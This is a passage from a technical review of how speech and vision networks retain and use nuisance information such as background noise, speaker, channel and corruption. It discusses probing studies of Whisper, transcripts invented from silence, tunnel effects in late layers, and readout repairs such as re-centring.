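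A few labelled examples from the new setting can also help to decide which invariance to trust. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for linear regression. Here features are invariant if their relation to the answer stays the same in the new setting, even if the features themselves become more or less common. Suppose there are M candidate models, each trained on plentiful old data with a different set of possibly invariant features, and n labelled examples from the new setting. If the best candidate's squared error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(M)/n, and the inputs have not changed too much, a careful procedure can do about as well as the best candidate. With 10 candidates and 100 examples, that margin is about 0.023, up to a constant factor. When the differences are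 smaller, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the candidates. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so knowing what stays invariant helps most when the new setting is very unlike the old one. Kostin and colleagues note that on realistic benchmarks, ordinary training on the old data often beats methods that rely on invariant features alone.

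## Recognisers that keep the noise and use it

Information about the noise in a recording can help a recogniser correct for it. In *noise-aware training*, engineers estimate the noise in each recording and give the estimate to the network as an extra input. Whisper receives no such estimate, but its encoder retains detailed information about background sounds, and some researchers believe this is why Whisper is so robust.

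### Giving the network a noise estimate

In any one frequency band, the power P of a noisy recording is roughly the power of the speech S plus the power of the noise N. A recogniser usually receives log P, but the words depend on log S. Rearranging P ≈ S + N gives

log S ≈ log P + log(1 − N/P).

Suppose P is 10. The speech power is 9 if the noise power is 1, but only 1 if the noise power is 9. A network that receives only log P for that band and moment gets the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. *Speech Enhancement In Multiple-Noise Conditions using Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that a network given both log P and an estimate of log N can learn this nonlinear relationship.

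The basic method averages the first and last ten frames of a recording, when the speaker is usually silent, and attaches this average to every frame. *Environmental Noise Embeddings for Robust Speech Recognition* (2016) reports a relative reduction in WER of about 2% on Aurora 4, the newspaper sentences with six added noises. A reduction of that size would lower the WER of Yu and colleagues' noise-trained network on that benchmark from 13.4% to about 13.1%. The gain may be small because the network also receives neighbouring frames, from which it can estimate the noise itself. A fixed estimate also misses any noise that starts in the middle of a sentence.

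Later versions improve the noise estimate. One updates it at every frame. Another, from *Frustratingly Easy Noise-aware Training of Acoustic Models* (2020), first runs a simpler recogniser to label each frame as speech or silence, then gives the main network the average speech frame and the average silent frame.

### Background sounds in Whisper's encoder

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, recorded in many different places and with many kinds of equipment. The training data included transcripts but no labels for background sounds. *Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Whisper's encoder discards those sounds.

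They first confirmed that Whisper is robust to noise. They mixed clean audiobook recordings with clips from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 environmental sounds in 50 classes, at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 dB down to −10 dB. Whisper's word error rate rose less than the other recognisers' did, including that of a version of wav2vec 2.0 built for robustness.

They then ran the ESC-50 clips on their own through each frozen encoder and trained a linear probe at every layer to classify the sound. In the other encoders, accuracy fell in the deeper layers, as one would expect if they gradually discard everything except speech. In Whisper, the sounds remained easy to identify through all 32 encoder layers, and the probe on the last layer was 87.0% accurate, compared with 2% for guessing.

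The other encoders contain much of the same information in their earlier layers. A classifier using a weighted average of all layers reached 90.2% accuracy with Whisper, 82.2% with the largest HuBERT and 78.5% with the robust wav2vec 2.0. The main difference is that more of the information reaches the end of Whisper's encoder, where the decoder can use it.

For each class of sound, Gong and colleagues also measured how much the WER increased when they raised the sound from 20 dB below the speech to 10 dB above it. They compared this increase with how well the last-layer probe identified the sound, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications. Whisper tended to be more robust to the sounds that the probe identified well. Most sounds that the probe identified poorly caused large increases in WER, while those it identified easily caused both small and large increases.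 Some sounds overlap so heavily with speech that no recogniser could be robust to them.

They conclude from this that being able to recognise a sound is necessary but not sufficient for being robust to it. They propose that Whisper first encodes the type of noise and then transcribes the speech conditioned on that type, as if it had learned noise-aware training from its data. They don't conclude that every robust recogniser works this way, and they still consider invariance a practical goal for self-supervised models or small datasets.

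The retained information about noise can be used for tasks other than transcription. Gong and colleagues added a small network that names background sounds while Whisper transcribes, with less than 1% extra computation. In *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023) connected a frozen Whisper to the language model LLaMA, which could then answer questions about the words and the background sounds together.

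### Does the transcript depend on the noise type?

For Whisper to condition on the noise, its encoder must represent the noise while someone is speaking, and the rest of the network must use that information to choose the words.

The ESC-50 probes don't establish the first part because the clips contained no speech. An encoder could represent a barking dog in detail when it is the only sound, but suppress it when someone talks. Later work makes this unlikely. The module that Gopal and colleagues placed after Whisper's frozen encoder identified the noise behind speech almost perfectly, and it could only have got that information from the encoder's output. Its internal features also grouped noisy speech from a second collection by noise type, although it had not been trained on any of those types.

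In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate the "clean" and "other" sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The best probe, at encoder layer 27, was 90.0% accurate. This is weaker evidence about noise, because the two sets contain different speakers and the "other" recordings can be difficult for reasons besides noise.

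The second part rests on the correlation across sound classes, which has other plausible explanations. A ticking clock is easy to identify and leaves most of the speech audible between ticks, whereas a continuous roar may be harder to identify and covers every word. Kovalev and Manocha found that as recorded sounds grew louder, dense ones generally hurt speech encoders' task performance more than sparse ones did. How often a sound occurs in the training data could also produce the correlation. Whisper may have learned both to represent common sounds and to transcribe speech over them, without the first ability contributing to the second.

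An activation-patching experiment could settle the question:

1. Mix the same recording with two sounds at the same SNR, such as rain and a vacuum cleaner, so that the words and their timing are identical.
2. Use other recordings to find the directions in an encoder layer along which the type of noise varies.
3. Run the rain version through Whisper, but replace its component along those directions with the component from the vacuum-cleaner version.
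4. Let the rest of Whisper transcribe the result, and compare the WER with that of the unaltered rain version.

If Whisper conditions on the noise type, then after the swap it should apply a correction for a vacuum cleaner to speech in the rain and make more errors. If it ignores the noise type, the WER should barely change. Swaps of the same size along random directions would show how much any disturbance of that size raises the WER. The experiment should also cover several layers, because the encoder may use the noise type halfway through and no longer use it by the last layer, where most of the probing evidence comes from.

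Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Gopal and colleagues remove noise information before Whisper's decoder, but they train new layers to repair the speech at the same time. Their low error rates show that the decoder can work without the noise information when it receives repaired speech, but not what unmodified Whisper does.

The closest causal test concerns a different nuisance condition, the source of the recording. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 open recognisers on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of speeches from the European Parliament. Its reference transcripts contain many errors. For example, they often leave out courtesies, so when a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", the transcript may begin "Mr President". The highest-scoring recognisers often reproduced such errors, which lowers their measured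 WER.

Lebryk and colleagues found that these recognisers could often transcribe the missing words correctly from only a short stretch of audio around them, so something in the longer recording was changing the transcript. In some cases, appending eight seconds of real benchmark audio to another clip brought the errors back. The researchers also used 22 pairs of clips to find a direction in one encoder layer that represents this context. Adding that direction made a recogniser reproduce the benchmark's errors, and removing it restored the spoken words.

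A recogniser can therefore keep a nuisance condition and use it to choose words, in this case as a shortcut to the expected transcript. Whisper could plausibly use noise type as a correction, but this hypothesis is untested.

### Small changes that a probe can read

A more recent study seems to contradict the finding that Whisper retains noise. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, compared six audio encoders and describes Whisper as "blind to signal degradation". The Fréchet distance compares two sets of recordings, such as clean clips and the same clips with noise. If the representations of the two sets have averages μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance tables Σ₁ and Σ₂, which describe how they spread, the distance is

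F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. Jeong averaged each encoder's final layer over time and tested white noise, muffling and reverberation. Because the encoders' scales differ enormously, Jeong divided log(1 + F) by the largest value that any alteration produced in the same encoder. On this scale, Whisper's average response to the three kinds of degradation was 0.147, while those of the other five encoders ranged from 0.309 to 0.463.

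A probe can still detect noise accurately when the distance is this small. Suppose noise moves every representation by 0.2 along one direction, and representations otherwise vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.02. The spread is the same with and without noise, so F = 0.2² = 0.04. If another alteration, such as playing the audio backwards, produces a distance of 20, Jeong's score for the noise is log(1.04)/log(21), or about 0.01. But a probe with its threshold halfway between the two conditions' averages, five standard deviations from each, will almost never be wrong.

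The Fréchet distance depends on how far the representations move, while the probe score depends on how large that movement is relative to the ordinary variation in the same direction. Whisper can therefore have a low Fréchet distance and a high probe score.

Jeong's scaling may exaggerate the difference between encoders. Whisper responded more strongly than the other five to reversed and shuffled audio, which probably raised its maximum and so lowered its score for noise. However, Kovalev and Manocha, who used ordinary variation in speech as their scale, also found that Whisper's encoders needed louder background sound than self-supervised ones to drift as far. Noise probably does move Whisper's representations relatively little, but consistently enough to reveal the type of noise.

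### Speaker information at right angles to speech sounds

Retained information is harmless to a linear readout if it lies at right angles to the readout's weights. The networks studied by Liu and colleagues keep information about the speaker's voice in roughly this way. In the largest network, the researchers compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with the speech-sound direction it matched best. The average alignment was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means two directions are at right angles and 1 means they coincide.

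This number is less striking than it looks, because random directions in a 512-dimensional representation are also nearly at right angles. The best match among a few dozen of them would have an alignment of about 0.1. But Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that the leading speaker and speech-sound directions were strongly aligned in an untrained version of the same network, so training had separated them.

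The separation is also useful for speakers who weren't used to find the directions. Liu and colleagues found the speaker directions from 251 people, then removed 57 of those directions from the representations of 40 others. A probe's error at naming the 40 speakers rose from 0.45% to 65.52%. They also tested whether a short sequence such as "aba" was closer to another "aba" than to "apa" when the speakers differed. The error rate on this test fell from 4.11% to 3.80%, so removing the speaker directions made the speech sounds slightly easier to tell apart.

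Subtracting each recording's average representation hid the speaker about equally well and lowered the comparison error to 4.03%. This works because a voice stays much the same throughout a recording, while the speech sounds keep changing. The separation between voice and speech sounds is imperfect. Two of the leading directions distinguished male from female voices but also carried some information about speech sounds, and removing more than about 50 speaker directions began to make the sounds harder to compare.

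Mohamed and colleagues extended the work to six trained networks, including HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. For their new measure, they removed the main speaker directions one at a time and recorded how much of the variation between speech sounds remained. They plotted this against the share of speaker variation removed. The area under the curve is high when the speaker and speech-sound subspaces are nearly at right angles. All six networks scored high. Within each network, probes for speech sounds tended to be more accurate on layers with better separation, with rank correlations from 0.54 to 1.0.

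A second property, isotropy, predicted probe accuracy more consistently. A set of points is *isotropic* if it spreads equally in all directions. The more isotropic the average representations of the speech sounds were, the better a probe could identify the sounds, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.90 within the trained networks. This makes sense because sounds that crowd along a few directions are harder to separate with flat boundaries. Isotropy of the individual frames mattered much less and correlated significantly with accuracy in only two of the six networks.

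These correlations are across layers that differ in many other ways, so they don't show that separating the speaker causes better recognition of speech sounds. Background noise may also behave differently from a speaker's voice, because it can mask parts of a word and so change the content directions, as in the earlier street example.

### Channel information and speech enhancement

Information about the recording channel also remains in many speech networks. In *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023) trained probes on four of them to classify audio as coming from a satellite broadcast, a high-quality video or a telephone call. One network identified Arabic dialects, one identified speakers, and the other two reconstructed masked audio. Using all of a network's layers, the probes were between 85.5% and 96.6%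 accurate, compared with 32.1% for always guessing the most common class. They were far less accurate on randomly assigned labels, so memorisation alone does not explain the result.

Channel information was available at every layer and spread over many units. When Chowdhury and colleagues kept a random 20% of the dialect network's units and set the rest to zero, the existing probe's accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 87.5%. Removing channel information from such a network would require finding many copies of it.

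They interpret the consistent accuracy as a sign that the networks handle different channels robustly, but a network could encode the channel at every layer and still fail on telephone calls. The probes may also have used differences other than the channel, because the telephone calls came from a separate collection, and the satellite and high-quality recordings came from different parts of another. None of the four networks was trained to transcribe speech, so the results may not extend to recognisers.

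Speech enhancers, which turn noisy audio into clean audio, have a stronger reason to represent noise, because they have to decide what to remove. Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, used CKA to compare each layer's representations of clean and noisy versions of the same speech. They varied the SNR from −10 to 30 dB and fitted a straight line for each layer ℓ:

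CKA ≈ αₗ + βₗ × SNR.

The intercept αₗ is the estimated similarity at 0 dB, and the slope βₗ measures how strongly the layer responds to the noise level.

In the enhancer MUSE, the similarity at 0 dB fell from 0.99 in the first encoder layer to 0.25 near the output. Sensitivity rose with depth within each block of encoder layers, dropped at the start of the next block, and was highest in the decoder, where skip connections bring back information from the encoder. A second enhancer, MP-SENet, also became more sensitive with depth. A third, Demucs, became less sensitive overall, and its middle layer was the most stable, so depth alone does not determine how sensitive a layer is to noise.

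An untrained MUSE had a CKA of at least 0.98 at every layer and noise level, so the later layers' sensitivity to noise comes from training. The high similarity in the early layers is not evidence that they learned to resist noise, because random weights produce it too. The later layers may be sensitive because they compute the correction to apply to the audio, which should depend on the noise, but Amar and colleagues did not test this.

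### Inventing text from noise and silence

The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, but Whisper often produces text for one. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 clips of non-speech sounds, artificial noise and silence, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Some credited a subtitling group. These phrases presumably come from the online videos in Whisper's training data, where a transcript may contain text for a stretch of music or silence.

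Animal noises tended to produce words like "woof" and "bark", so information about a background sound can evidently reach the transcript. But the sound explains only part of the behaviour. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to a fixed length, at most 31% of the invented text matched the text for the original clip. One-second clips produced text 52.1% of the time, compared with 11.6% for ten-second clips and 62.3% for thirty-second clips. Adding silence before or after real speech also led to detectable invented text in 17.1% of recordings, not far below the 21.1% for other sounds. An encoder that perfectly removed background noise would therefore not prevent invented text.

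The decoder seems to be a large part of the cause. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared Whisper with a recogniser trained with CTC, which labels the audio frame by frame instead of generating text like a language model. On 8,732 clips of city sounds, Whisper produced text for 99.97% and the CTC recogniser for 13.52%. The two also differ in their training data, so the decoder may not explain the whole gap. Whisper's rate also depends heavily on its settings. It was 76.08% in another study of the same clips that used Whisper's built-in filter, which rejects audio that the decoder rates as unlikely to contain speech.

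Wang and colleagues then disabled the same numbered attention heads in every layer of Whisper's decoder, which has 20 heads per layer. Disabling three of the 20 reduced the rate from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the WER on clean audiobooks from 2.12% to 3.57%, so these heads evidently also help transcribe real speech. Retraining only those three on non-speech audio with empty transcripts worked better, giving a rate of 15.51% and a WER of 2.19%.

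Changing the encoder's representations can also prevent much of the invented text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear classifier could predict from Whisper's encoder which non-speech clips would produce text, and that it predicted better from deeper layers. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each representation as a much longer list of numbers, of which only 50 are active. They adjusted the numbers that best predicted invented text and converted the list back. For Whisper's large-v3 model, the share of non-speech clips that produced text fell from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small increase in errors on speech. This is causal evidence that, at least when nobody is speaking, the decoder uses something in the encoder's representation of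 a sound to produce text. However, the adjusted numbers need not represent the type of sound.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, made a similar change in the decoder. They compared the decoder's representations of non-speech clips that did and did not produce text, then removed the four directions in layer 28 along which the two groups differed most. This makes Whisper's own filter more likely to reject a clip. On environmental sounds held out from the analysis, the rate of invented text fell from 44.25% to 1.50%.

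The altered model also rejected 9.69% of real audiobook recordings in a validation set, and its WER there rose from 3.96% to 11.59%. The directions therefore matter for speech too, unlike the speaker directions that Liu and colleagues could remove with almost no loss. Applying the change only when Whisper already gave at least a 5% probability of no speech lowered the rejection rate to 1.85% and the WER to 5.32%. The rate of invented text was then 8.38%.

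Whisper's decoder contains the information it would need to output no text for non-speech sounds. Glazer and colleagues selected non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words, and trained linear probes to distinguish them from real speech. At decoder layers 10 to 28, the probes were 100% accurate on a dataset of 800 clips. The speech and non-speech clips came from different collections, which may have made the task easier, but the result is still a clear case of a probe recovering information that the output does not reflect.

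They also studied repetition, in which Whisper writes the same phrase repeatedly, often because the audio is unclear or very noisy. They collected 102 recordings that triggered it and replaced the output of one decoder component at a time with its output for clean speech. Only changes to *cross-attention*, the component through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, had a measurable effect. Replacing it in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and replacing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Replacing a single head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. These figures measure how often the repetition stopped, and the new transcript could still be wrong.

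Whisper can also fall into repetition on clear speech if the decoder receives a representation that the encoder has not finished processing. When Glazer and colleagues skipped the last encoder layers and passed an earlier layer's output straight to the decoder, ordinary recordings produced repetition. It began with output from layer 27 and peaked around layer 30, where it affected about 60% of the samples. The final two layers restored fluent transcripts.

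## Where in the network a shift does its damage

Glazer and colleagues used probes to show that when Whisper outputs words for a clip that contains no speech, its decoder often still holds the information that nobody was speaking. In these cases, the readout fails to use that information correctly. A network can also fail because an earlier layer has already discarded information the readout needed. The output alone does not show which failure occurred.

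In the earlier telephone example, an encoder that discards noise mapped "seven" to (−0.3, 0), and the readout output "eleven". If the encoder maps "eleven" over the same line to (−1.3, 0), the words are still distinct, and moving the threshold from 0 to −0.8 corrects the error. This kind of error is called *misread content*. If the encoder also maps "eleven" to (−0.3, 0), the error is *lost content*, because no readout can distinguish the words.

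### Training a fresh readout on every layer

The usual test uses linear probes, but trains them to predict the task content instead of the nuisance condition.

1. Freeze the network and store every layer's representations of labelled inputs, some familiar and some shifted.
2. On each layer, train one classifier on familiar inputs and another on shifted inputs.
3. Test both on new shifted inputs.

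If the classifier trained on shifted inputs does well on the last layer but the one trained on familiar inputs does badly, the last layer still contains the task content but encodes it differently. If both do badly on the last layer but a classifier can do well on an earlier layer, the layers in between have lost the content.

Information is "lost" here when a simple classifier can't recover it. A later layer can never hold more information about the word than the layer before it, but it often holds it in a form that is easier for a simple classifier to use. A classifier trained on very few shifted examples can also do badly just because it has too little data, so the amount of shifted data matters in every comparison.

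### Late layers that compress too much

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, ran linear probes through image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Accuracy on these classes rose through the early layers, then nearly levelled off. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, a probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the *extractor* and the rest the *tunnel*. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the tunnel began at layer 20 of 34.

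The tunnel adds little accuracy but changes the representation greatly. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which a layer's representations vary appreciably. In VGG-19, the count fell to roughly the number of classes. The representations of each class moved closer to their centre, while the centres of different classes moved apart. This resembles Achille and Soatto's minimal representation.

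They then trained new probes on labelled images of ten classes that the network had never seen. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. Misreading cannot explain the fall, because these probes were trained on the new classes. But new classes are a harsher test than new conditions, because the details that separate a lamp from a cup are nuisances in a task about cats and trucks, and training did not require the network to keep them.

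In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five of the classes and then on the other five. When they joined the new extractor to the old tunnel, accuracy on the first five classes was 50.7%, down from 92.0%. Retraining the readout after the tunnel raised it only to 56.1%, but attaching a new readout directly to the extractor raised it to 74.4%. The tunnel had therefore lost content that the extractor still held. The extractor had probably lost some as well, since 74.4% is still far below 92.0%.

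Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the effect is, with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each unfamiliar dataset they trained probes on its labelled images and computed

r = 100 × (accuracy at the last layer before the output) / (accuracy at the best layer).

An r of 100 means the late layers lose nothing. Averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets, r was below 80, termed a strong tunnel, in 39 networks. It was between 80 and 90 in 13 networks, between 90 and 95 in eight, and at least 95 in four.

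Several design choices made a large difference. The table gives the average r in matched comparisons.

| Change to the network or its training | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding randomly cropped and flipped images | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Removing the first two steps that shrink the image | 64.9 | 84.4 |
| Going from 11 layers to 17 | 89.2 | 69.4 |

The number of classes mattered even more. Dividing 10,000 training images among 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, whereas adding more images per class had little effect. A network needs more directions to separate more classes, so it compresses fewer of them away. Higher image resolution also helped, though its effect on r was small.

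Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 networks had a weak one. The 39 strong tunnels don't show how common the problem is in practice, because most of the 64 networks were trained on 100 classes or fewer, many of them with low-resolution images. Harun and colleagues propose that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until it fills the whole network.

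They also repeated the two-task experiment with a ResNet-18 and 100 classes, and got the opposite result. A retrained readout recovered more of the first task after the tunnel (57.2%) than directly after the extractor (52.5%). Whether late layers destroy useful content or supply it can thus depend on the network.

### Familiar classes under new conditions

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, kept the classes the same and changed the conditions. They covered four kinds of shift:

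- a changed link between colour and label, in coloured handwritten digits
- changed proportions of subgroups, in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs
- added noise, blur and similar corruptions, in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images
- changed style, such as silhouettes, in ImageNet images.

In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and gender is a nuisance that correlates with it. MultiCelebA is a harder version with several spurious correlations. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of new linear classifiers on frozen networks. The "familiar" classifiers were trained on the network's own training data, and the "shifted" ones on a held-out set in which every subgroup was equally common.

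| Dataset | Familiar, last layer | Familiar, best earlier layer | Shifted, last layer | Shifted, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

On CelebA, changing only the last-layer classifier's training data raised its accuracy by 32.6 points. Also moving the classifier to an earlier layer added just 1.1 points. The last layer had kept nearly all the information about hair colour, so most of the original failure came from how the classifier used that information.

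The two "familiar" columns suggest why the readout went wrong. For each subgroup, Uselis and Oh compared the average squared distance D between training and test images with the average among the training images alone:

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|.

The score is 0 if new members of a group are as far from the training members as the training members are from one another. For rare groups, such as blond men, it was highest at the last layer. This may be because the network memorised its few training examples of blond men and so represented them differently from new ones. If so, a readout trained on those last-layer representations would learn the wrong boundary, and an earlier layer, with less memorisation, would give it better examples to learn from.

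With corrupted images, more of the task content is actually lost by the last layer. Uselis and Oh trained linear classifiers on half of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test images and tested them on the other half. In a ResNet-18, accuracy was 70.3% at the last layer and 75.7% two layers earlier. A classifier with 512 hidden units reached only 71.0% at the last layer, so the limits of a linear classifier don't fully explain the gap. Layer size doesn't explain it either, because the best earlier layer still led by 74.6% to 69.9% after they reduced every layer to 512 numbers. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, the last layer trailed the best earlier one by only 1.3 points.

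Gains were small when the image style changed. Classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs improved by about two points on silhouettes and on images with conflicting shape and texture, and by less than one point on two other collections. These estimates are optimistic because Uselis and Oh used the test images to choose the best layer.

The "familiar" classifiers in the table learned only from familiar images, but Uselis and Oh used the held-out shifted set to choose the layer and the training settings. Someone with no shifted data could not choose the layer this way, and choosing it by accuracy on familiar data would give the wrong one, since that accuracy is generally highest at or near the last layer. When Uselis and Oh trained classifiers on at most 3% of the shifted set, earlier layers beat the last layer by wider margins of 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on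 MultiCelebA.

### A displacement that all inputs share

Misread content is easiest to repair when the shift moves every representation in the same way. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, split the change at the last layer before the output into three parts. If h is the representation of a clean image and h′ that of its corrupted version,

h′ = h + Δ + Δ_c + δ,

where Δ is the average change over all images, Δ_c is the additional average change for class c, and δ is what remains for the individual image. They measured these parts on 50,000 images with strong random (Gaussian) noise, using a vision transformer. The average cosine similarity between h′ and h was −0.44, so the noise had turned the typical representation by more than a right angle. Subtracting Δ raised the similarity to 0.51, and subtracting Δ_c as well raised it only to 0.64. The shared part therefore accounted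 for most of the change in direction.

Under the readout rule, a displacement Δ shared by all images adds w_c · Δ to the score of a class with weights w_c. This has the same effect as an error of w_c · Δ in the class's constant b_c, so correcting the constants undoes the damage without changing the encoder or the weights.

Computing Δ requires clean images, but Murphy and colleagues avoid this. Under idealised assumptions about training, the clean representations average to zero, so the average m of the shifted representations is itself an estimate of Δ. Their method keeps a running average of unlabelled shifted images and subtracts it:

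w_c · (h′ − m) + b_c.

In the earlier street example, subtracting the average of the two noisy representations, (−2, 2), restores the clean ones. This works because the two words are equally common. If people said only "seven" on the street, the average would be (−1, 2), and subtracting it would leave (0, 0), which contains no information about the word.

The danger seems smaller when there are many classes. Murphy and colleagues estimated m from 50 images of a single ImageNet class, and subtracting it still raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than three points. Subtracting that class's own average along with the displacement probably harms mostly that class.

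The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs before and after re-centring on 512 unlabelled images of each corruption. Murphy and colleagues measured accuracy on those same images.

| Corruption | Original | Re-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 32.6% | 58.2% |
| Fog | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| Glass blur | 35.3% | 37.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 55.6% | 59.2% |

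Reduced contrast mainly caused misreading that one vector can correct. Under Gaussian noise, removing the shared displacement greatly improved the cosine similarity but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. A possible explanation, based on the readout rule, is that w_c · Δ is nearly the same for every class, so the displacement raises or lowers all the scores together and leaves their order unchanged, however large it is. In that case, the remaining errors must come from the other parts of the change caused by the noise.

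Murphy and colleagues tested only vision transformers and only the last layer. Re-centring also assumes that the averaged images share one condition, although Murphy and colleagues offer a version for conditions that change over time, which gives more weight to recent images.

### Classes that break into fragments

The part of the change that differs between images can scatter a class's representations instead of moving them together. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) studied this in a vision transformer trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Using 200 test images, 20 from each class, they linked any two whose last-layer representations were closer than a chosen cosine distance. Images connected through a chain of links form a cluster. They then repeated this with corrupted images.

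| Images | Accuracy | Clusters | Purity | Share of a class in its largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise, mildest | 88.7% | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur, strongest | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Fog, strongest | 75.8% | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

*Purity* is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Purity stayed high, so Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption splits classes into smaller clusters instead of merging them.

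The shattering is clear, but the evidence against merging is weak. Purity rises automatically as clusters shrink, and reaches 1 if every image is its own cluster. With 128 clusters for 200 images, the average cluster has fewer than two members. Accuracy also fell by 27.5 points, so many images ended up on the wrong side of a class boundary. Athreya and Rosen also found that under another corruption, which turned 10% of the pixels black or white, most classes quickly merged into a single cluster and accuracy fell to 62.0%.

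Fragmentation does not always cause errors either, because a linear readout can classify a fragmented class correctly if all its fragments lie on the correct side of the decision boundary. Fog and motion blur produced the same number of clusters, but accuracy was six points lower in fog.

A displacement shared by all images cannot explain the fragments. It leaves the Euclidean distances within a class unchanged, and if it is large, it makes all representations point in more similar directions, which would reduce their cosine distances. The fragments must come largely from changes specific to each image, which re-centring does not remove. This fits the small benefit of re-centring under Gaussian noise, although the two studies used different networks and photographs.

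### Adding noise inside a speech network

Another way to look for a vulnerable layer is to disturb one layer at a time. Rajendran and Zou (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this with a wav2vec2 recogniser trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. They added random numbers to one layer's output,

h′ = h + ρg,

where each number in g comes independently from a bell curve with variance 1 and ρ sets the strength. The remaining layers then ran as usual, and they measured the WER.

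Noise in layers 6 to 8 did the most damage. Rajendran and Zou infer that these layers hold higher-level information, such as word content and context, which the surrounding audio cannot easily restore. But they point out that layers may differ in scale. Noise with ρ = 0.1 is about as large as values typically around 0.1, but would barely change values around 10. When they repeated the experiment with noise proportional to each value, h(1 + ρg), almost every layer was robust and only layer 11 was highly sensitive. The apparent weakness of layers 6 to 8 may therefore be mostly due to scale.

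Even with the scale corrected, the experiment does not show where in the network acoustic noise does its damage. Injected noise changes each number independently, while street noise passes through the earlier layers first and moves the representation in particular directions. In the earlier example, "seven" was (0.1, 1) and the readout used only the sign of the first number, so a noise that reversed the second number did no harm. Injected noise with ρ = 0.2 is usually a much smaller change, but it makes the first number negative about 31% of the time. A layer can therefore be fragile under injected noise but safe under every noise that the microphone picks up.

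Conversely, a shift can remove content before the first layer, as when a loud lorry completely covers a consonant. Later layers could then have no way to recover the word, even if they all tolerate injected noise well.

Rajendran and Zou also added white noise to the audio and measured how far each layer's output moved. The distance shrank with depth, except at layer 11. The effect of this noise therefore did not grow at layers 6 to 8, even though those layers had been the most sensitive to additive noise injected directly. These distances have the same problem of scale, and white noise is only a simple stand-in for real background sound, which they left for future work. Layer 11 stood out in both experiments, and it is close to where Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that Wav2Vec2 becomes less invariant.

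Researchers can locate the damage from real noise by training new readouts on each layer's response to noisy speech, or by patching activations between the clean and noisy runs.

### Choosing a repair

If the encoder has lost the content, it needs retraining on data that include the new condition, unless an earlier layer still holds the content and can feed a new readout. If the content is there but the readout misreads it, the repair can take much less work, and the simplest one needs no labels. Murphy and colleagues gained about 1.5 points on corrupted ImageNet images by re-centring on a single image, and got most of the possible benefit with 64. Re-centring corrects only changes that all inputs share, so the content may still be there if it fails. The next step is to train new readouts on several layers, using a small labelled sample from the new condition. There is a good case for changing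 the encoder only if those readouts also fail with enough examples to train them properly.

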